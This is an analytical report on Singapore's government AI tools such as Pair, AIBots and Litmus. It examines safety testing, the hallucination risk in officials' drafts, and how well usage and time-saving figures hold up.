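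Litmus grew out of a trial on two chatbots intended for the public. In *Measuring What Matters*, Jia Yi Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,600 basic hostile prompts and turned them into 33,600 harder ones by adding known tricks for getting round a model's defences. The prompts covered offensive content, political content, and specialised advice on matters such as medicine, law or money. The researchers sent them to each chatbot as an ordinary user would. The safety score was the share of responses that were safe, but the researchers did not publish the two chatbots' scores. The tests let developers fix weaknesses before launch.

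The paper warns that "a perfect score does not imply zero risk", and the score does not measure whether a chatbot is useful. The questions on specialised advice come closest to testing accuracy, but they test whether the chatbot declines to give medical advice, not whether its medical facts are right.

None of Sentinel's five filters checks a reply against the facts, although GovTech also advertises Sentinel as protection against hallucination. For example, a polite, relevant letter that gave the wrong income ceiling would pass all five.

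### Errors that an officer cannot see

Ong Li Min and Jason Grant Allen of Singapore Management University raised this problem early, in a commentary that GovInsider published in full and The Straits Times published in a shorter version on 6 July 2023. They accepted that language models could save time on research and first drafts, but ruled out using the technology available then to determine which law applies to a case, let alone to decide an application. They asked whether the user is "qualified and equipped to validate the output", and warned that officials would have many more supposed facts to check.

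Their other objections would apply even if every fact were right. People expect a human to write certain messages, and an American university had caused anger with a condolence note partly written by ChatGPT. Accountability is also difficult, because legal responsibility often depends on what a particular person knew or intended, and it can already be hard to trace a decision to one person in a large organisation. Ong and Allen granted that holding each officer responsible "might resolve some issues of clarity", but thought that building such tools into the public service needed more consideration.

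Weng (2023), director of the National AI Office, replied nine days later in *Public service will manage risks of using AI*. Weng thanked the two critics and said that the government had set rules on data security and would be "extra careful" with services for the public, and that every officer remained responsible for their work. Weng also disclosed that Pair had helped improve the letter, but added that "we are fully accountable and responsible for it."

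The demonstration was neat, but it showed an easy case, because Weng knew the government's policy and could judge every sentence of a short letter about it. Ong and Allen asked about an officer who does not already know the answer, and the reply did not address that.

GovTech has since measured the harder case in its own research. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) wrote 331 questions from official material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. They removed the fact that answered each question from the documents, then asked GPT-4o the question. The correct response was to say that the documents did not contain the answer.

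In the best set-up, with strict instructions to rely only on the documents, the model declined to answer 60.7% of the time. Only 33% of the answers it did give were even partly correct, so about 26 of every 100 questions got a mostly wrong answer. With looser instructions and all the remaining documents in the prompt, it declined only 27% of the time.

The researchers also tried an automatic checker, a Google model that could search the web. Almost 99% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong, but it also marked 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual. If it had the same error rate on the best set-up, about 15 of those 26 wrong answers would have reached the officer marked as factual.

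These questions were deliberately unfair, and an officer who pastes in the right rules should see far fewer errors. But documents are often missing in an office, and newer models still have the problem. In August 2026, GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* ran a similar test on many models. They refused or safely redirected 87% of harmful prompts on average, but scored only 58% on handling questions whose answer was missing, where no model on the leaderboard scored above 70%.

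Making the officer responsible works when the officer knows the subject well or can compare the draft with a source. Other officers have a reason to check but no way to do it. An officer who asks an AIBot about a rule that nobody uploaded may get a confident answer, check it against the uploaded documents, and find nothing that contradicts it. Kok's worry about workers who accept whatever looks correct would apply here even to a conscientious officer. Making the officer responsible does settle who has to correct the mistake, which matters to the resident, but only after the letter has gone out. Pair's new links to legislation and court judgments are more likely to help officers catch errors before then, provided they open the originals.

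Checking the AI's work will get harder as GovTech moves from chatbots to agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. An officer can read a chatbot's draft before sending it, but an agent may act before anyone has checked its work. In mid-2026 GovTech was testing a platform for agents, the AI Assistant Desk, according to HRD's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway* (2026). The plans include a registry of who owns each agent and what it does, and controls that can stop agents from deleting files or e-mailing people outside the government.

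## How many officers use Pair, and what has it saved?

Pair had 94,559 monthly active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Open Government Products (OGP). That is about 63% of Singapore's 150,000 public officers. OGP estimates that the tool saves them 1.51 million hours a month. The user count is probably sound, because software can record it automatically. The estimate of hours saved depends on how long officers would have taken without Pair, and OGP does not explain how it worked that out.

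### Counting the users

Most of the figures below come from ministers or from OGP's own pages. In *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good*, Roy Choudhury attributes the October 2024 figure to a speech by Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's chief technology officer. The most exact figure for May 2025 comes from *pair chat* (2025), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory.

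| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | About 4,000 | Registered users | Puthucheary |
| Mid-2023 | Over 11,000 | Users in the first two months of the trial | Open Government Products |
| Mid-2023 | Over 4,500 | Weekly active users in the same trial | Open Government Products |
| October 2024 | 55,000, half of them active | Users; no period given for "active" | Chang, in Roy Choudhury |
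| May 2025 | About 100,000 | Users | The ministry, in Abdullah |
| May 2025 | About 50,000 | Regular users; no period given | Teo, in Abdullah |
| May 2025 | 108,755 | Total users | Civic Tech Field Guide |
| Second half of 2025 | 78,517 | Monthly active users | Open Government Products |
| November 2025 | About 80% of 150,000, or 120,000 | Officers who have ever used Pair Chat | MDDI |
| July to September 2026 | 94,559 | Monthly active users | Open Government Products |

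Some of these rows count total sign-ups and others count active users, so they do not form one series. Total sign-ups can only rise, because an officer who tried Pair once in 2023 still counts. The number of active users fell by 4% in the latest quarter, from about 98,500. Monthly use has still grown by about 20% since the second half of 2025, although comparing the 120,000 sign-ups of November 2025 with the 94,559 active users of 2026 would wrongly suggest that Pair had lost a fifth of its users.

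The counts of "active" users are also hard to compare. OGP counted weekly users during the trial and now counts monthly users, which gives a higher number for the same behaviour. Chang and Teo gave no period. Some of the increase from 50,000 regular users in May 2025 to 78,517 a few months later may therefore come from a change of definition.

Even the share of officers who have ever used Pair is uncertain. The ministry put it at 80% in November 2025, while Pair's website listed 70% in the second half of that year. The website's figure may be older, or the two percentages may be based on different totals. OGP opened Pair to schools and to SingHealth, a public hospital group, in the second quarter of 2024. If hospital staff are counted as users but not among the 150,000 officers, all the percentages are somewhat too high.

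Chang reported 16,000 active users in 97 agencies in October 2024 for AIBots, the platform officers use to build their own chatbots. By November 2025 officers had created over 20,000 bots. A bot takes minutes to make, so many of these are probably abandoned experiments, and a count of the bots used each month would be more informative.

None of this shows what officers do with the tools, but OGP writes on its 2026 report card that most officers use AI "only for basic tasks like search and rewriting". Kok drew a similar contrast between high adoption and low transformation when describing other organisations.

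### Pair's 75 minutes per task

OGP's latest estimate is that Pair saves 75 minutes per task, down 7% from the previous quarter. GovTech's *Annual Report 2024/2025* put the saving at 50 minutes as of March 2025, for coding, writing and data analysis. OGP calls its figure "estimated" but does not say whether officers reported the minutes saved in a survey or staff assumed a saving for each kind of task. It reports no comparison with officers who did the same work without Pair.

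The figures are hard to reconcile. In May 2025 Civic Tech Field Guide listed an estimated time saving of 49%. If that figure and the 50-minute saving describe the same tasks, the average task would take an officer about 102 minutes without Pair and 52 with it. Some tasks take that long, such as writing a first draft of a policy paper, but OGP says the main uses are searching and rewriting, which mostly take less time.

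The estimated saving of 1.51 million hours a month works out to 16 hours per active user, or about 45 minutes every working day. Over a year, it would equal the work of some 9,000 full-time officers. A saving that large should have visible effects, perhaps shorter queues or vacancies that agencies no longer need to fill. The total was 832,280 hours a month in the second half of 2025, and most of the increase since then came from a 50% rise in the estimated hours saved per user.

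The *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025), from Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), found a smaller saving in a similar exercise: civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's AI assistant. GDS used usage data, a user survey, feedback forms and five focus groups. Usage data cannot show how long a task would otherwise have taken, so the 26 minutes presumably rest on what participants said. The British government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* nevertheless converts them into the equivalent of a full year's work by 1,130 people, out of 20,000 in the trial.

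People who estimate their own time savings have to guess how long the same task would have taken that day without the tool, and they may forget the time they spent checking the answer. Such estimates still have some value, since an officer who writes the same kind of letter every week has a fair idea of how long it used to take. But an average across 94,559 people and every sort of task is much weaker evidence than timing one sort of letter with a stopwatch.

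Pair's costs are better documented. OGP spent $2.95 million on it in the quarter, presumably in Singapore dollars, or $10.40 a month per active user. This monthly cost per user rose by $3.01 from the previous quarter, mainly because infrastructure costs rose by 49% to $2.25 million. An older OGP page gives a cost of $13.19 per user but doesn't state the period, so it doesn't show whether Pair has become cheaper. Open Government Products' *Report cards at OGP* explains that the team publishes costs to stay accountable to taxpayers. The team does seem to mean this, since the Pair card shows spending rising while the number of users falls.

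At that price, if an hour of an officer's time costs the government $40 (an illustrative figure), Pair covers its cost by saving each active user 16 minutes a month, so it doesn't need to save 75 minutes per task. Pair very likely covers its cost, provided that officers use the time saved and don't lose more time correcting errors in its drafts.

### The call-centre figures

In October 2024, Chang said that AI in the ServiceSG call centres, which answer government hotlines, let agents handle 40% more calls and freed 750 hours per agent. This tool is separate from Pair. It transcribes and summarises each call, so agents have less to write up afterwards, and it produced 15,000 summaries a month.

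The first two numbers are inconsistent if read in the obvious way. If an agent who works 2,000 hours a year handles 40% more calls in the same hours, each call takes 1/1.4 of the old time, or about 29% less. The old number of calls would then take about 1,430 hours, leaving about 570 free, not 750.

There are at least two ways to get to 750:

- A working year of 250 days at 7.5 hours a day has 1,875 hours, and 40% of that is exactly 750. This is how long the extra calls would have taken at the old speed. It is a reasonable measure of extra work, but the agent has no spare hours to show for it, because the extra calls have filled them.
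- If each of the 15,000 monthly summaries saves three minutes, the total is also exactly 750 hours. In that case the figure is a monthly total for all the agents together, and "per agent" is a mistake.

Roy Choudhury gives no period for the 750 hours, so we can't calculate which figure is right. GovTech's annual report says that automatic transcription cut the time agents spend documenting a case by 72%, or about 99 seconds per call. That makes the 40% figure plausible, because if a call and its paperwork used to take just under six minutes, saving 99 seconds would let an agent take 40% more calls. The figure of 750 hours per agent looks doubtful, because an agent would need to take about 27,000 calls a year, or 109 every working day, to save that much. Saving 99 seconds on each of 15,000 calls comes to roughly 410 hours a month for the whole operation, which is probably the safest estimate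 of what the tool saved.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) cites a controlled study of similar work, customer support, in which staff with an AI assistant were 14% more productive on average than staff without it. The tools may well differ, so this does not refute Chang's 40%, but the 14% comes from a comparison with people who lacked the tool, and Chang mentioned no such comparison.

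### Claims for other tools

Officials have published savings for several more specialised tools. Mahzam (2026), in *Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam's Speech at Microsoft Public Sector Solutions Day*, said that Scribe saves medical social workers 36 minutes per conversation by transcribing it and drafting a summary. Scribe and Pair are separate products that both came out of OGP's hackathon. ETHOS's *Solving Real World Problems in the Public Service with AI* (2025), an article by GovTech's chief technology officer, gives figures for SmartCompose, which drafts e-mail replies, and for the Social Report Companion, which turns caseworkers' short notes into sections of a report. At the event where Chang spoke, the Ministry of Manpower's chief information officer described Sensemaker, a tool for analysing large numbers of e-mails and survey responses.

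| Tool | Reported saving | Works out at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1.51 million hours a month | 16 hours a month per active user | Open Government Products |
| Scribe | 36 minutes per conversation | | Mahzam |
| SmartCompose | E-mail reply cut from 20 minutes to 5.4 | 14.6 minutes per e-mail; about 3,100 hours over 12,850 e-mails | ETHOS |
| Social Report Companion | 163 hours over 4,693 report sections | About 2 minutes per section | ETHOS |
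| Sensemaker | 5,000 hours a year (expected) | About 17 hours a year for each of some 300 users | Roy Choudhury |

No speaker or agency explained how staff had timed the work, mentioned a comparison group, or said which figures were users' own estimates. Scribe's 36 minutes could easily be an estimate, and the 20 minutes that an e-mail supposedly took before SmartCompose looks like a round guess. The call centre's 99 seconds may be more reliable, since call-centre systems often log the time between calls.

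The Social Report Companion does one job and saves two minutes each time. Sensemaker's users expect to save about as much time in a year as OGP says a Pair user saves in a month. Pair does more kinds of work, and people may use it many times a day, so its total should be higher. But a saving of 75 minutes on an average task is five times the saving claimed for an e-mail reply.

GovTech ran a more formal evaluation of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, and reported the pilot study in *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024). Pair has many times more users than any programming tool and deserves an evaluation at least as formal.

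### What would show a better service

If an officer drafts a reply to a rejected grant applicant in 20 minutes instead of an hour, but the letter then waits three days for a supervisor's approval, the applicant won't notice the difference. The 40% increase in calls may not benefit the public either, and could even be a bad sign if some callers are ringing back because the first answer was wrong.

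Better evidence would track what happens to applicants, including the number of days from application to decision, the share of replies that people have to query, and the share of decisions that officials later reverse. GovTech's *AI Applications in Government* (2024) says the OneService chatbot, through which residents report problems such as broken facilities, cut resolution times by up to two working days. That figure is the best case rather than the average, but it measures something residents would care about. GovTech's *Building better, faster* (2026) promises citizens faster processing and clearer communication from AIBots and similar tools, but gives no figures for either.

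Surveys of officials cannot fill this gap. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries. Of those who used AI, 79% said it had improved their productivity, but only 29% said it had raised what others expected of them at work. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt how far AI has changed the work. It could also mean that staff keep the time they save, or spend it on doing the job more carefully, which might benefit the public but would not appear in a count of cases. More than 70% used generative AI to write e-mails, while work directly with the public was among the least common uses. The survey did not include Singapore, and the respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, who probably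 like technology more than most officials do.

The government opened Pair in stages, first to seven agencies, then to 5,000 officers and then to everyone. This was a good chance to measure the tool's effect, because the reply times and error rates of similar offices still waiting for access could have served as a comparison. Few such offices are left now, but OGP could run a similar comparison for each new feature by giving it to randomly chosen agencies first. Assessors who did not know which group each letter came from could then mark the letters for accuracy. The timing should include the minutes that officers spend checking drafts and that colleagues spend correcting them.
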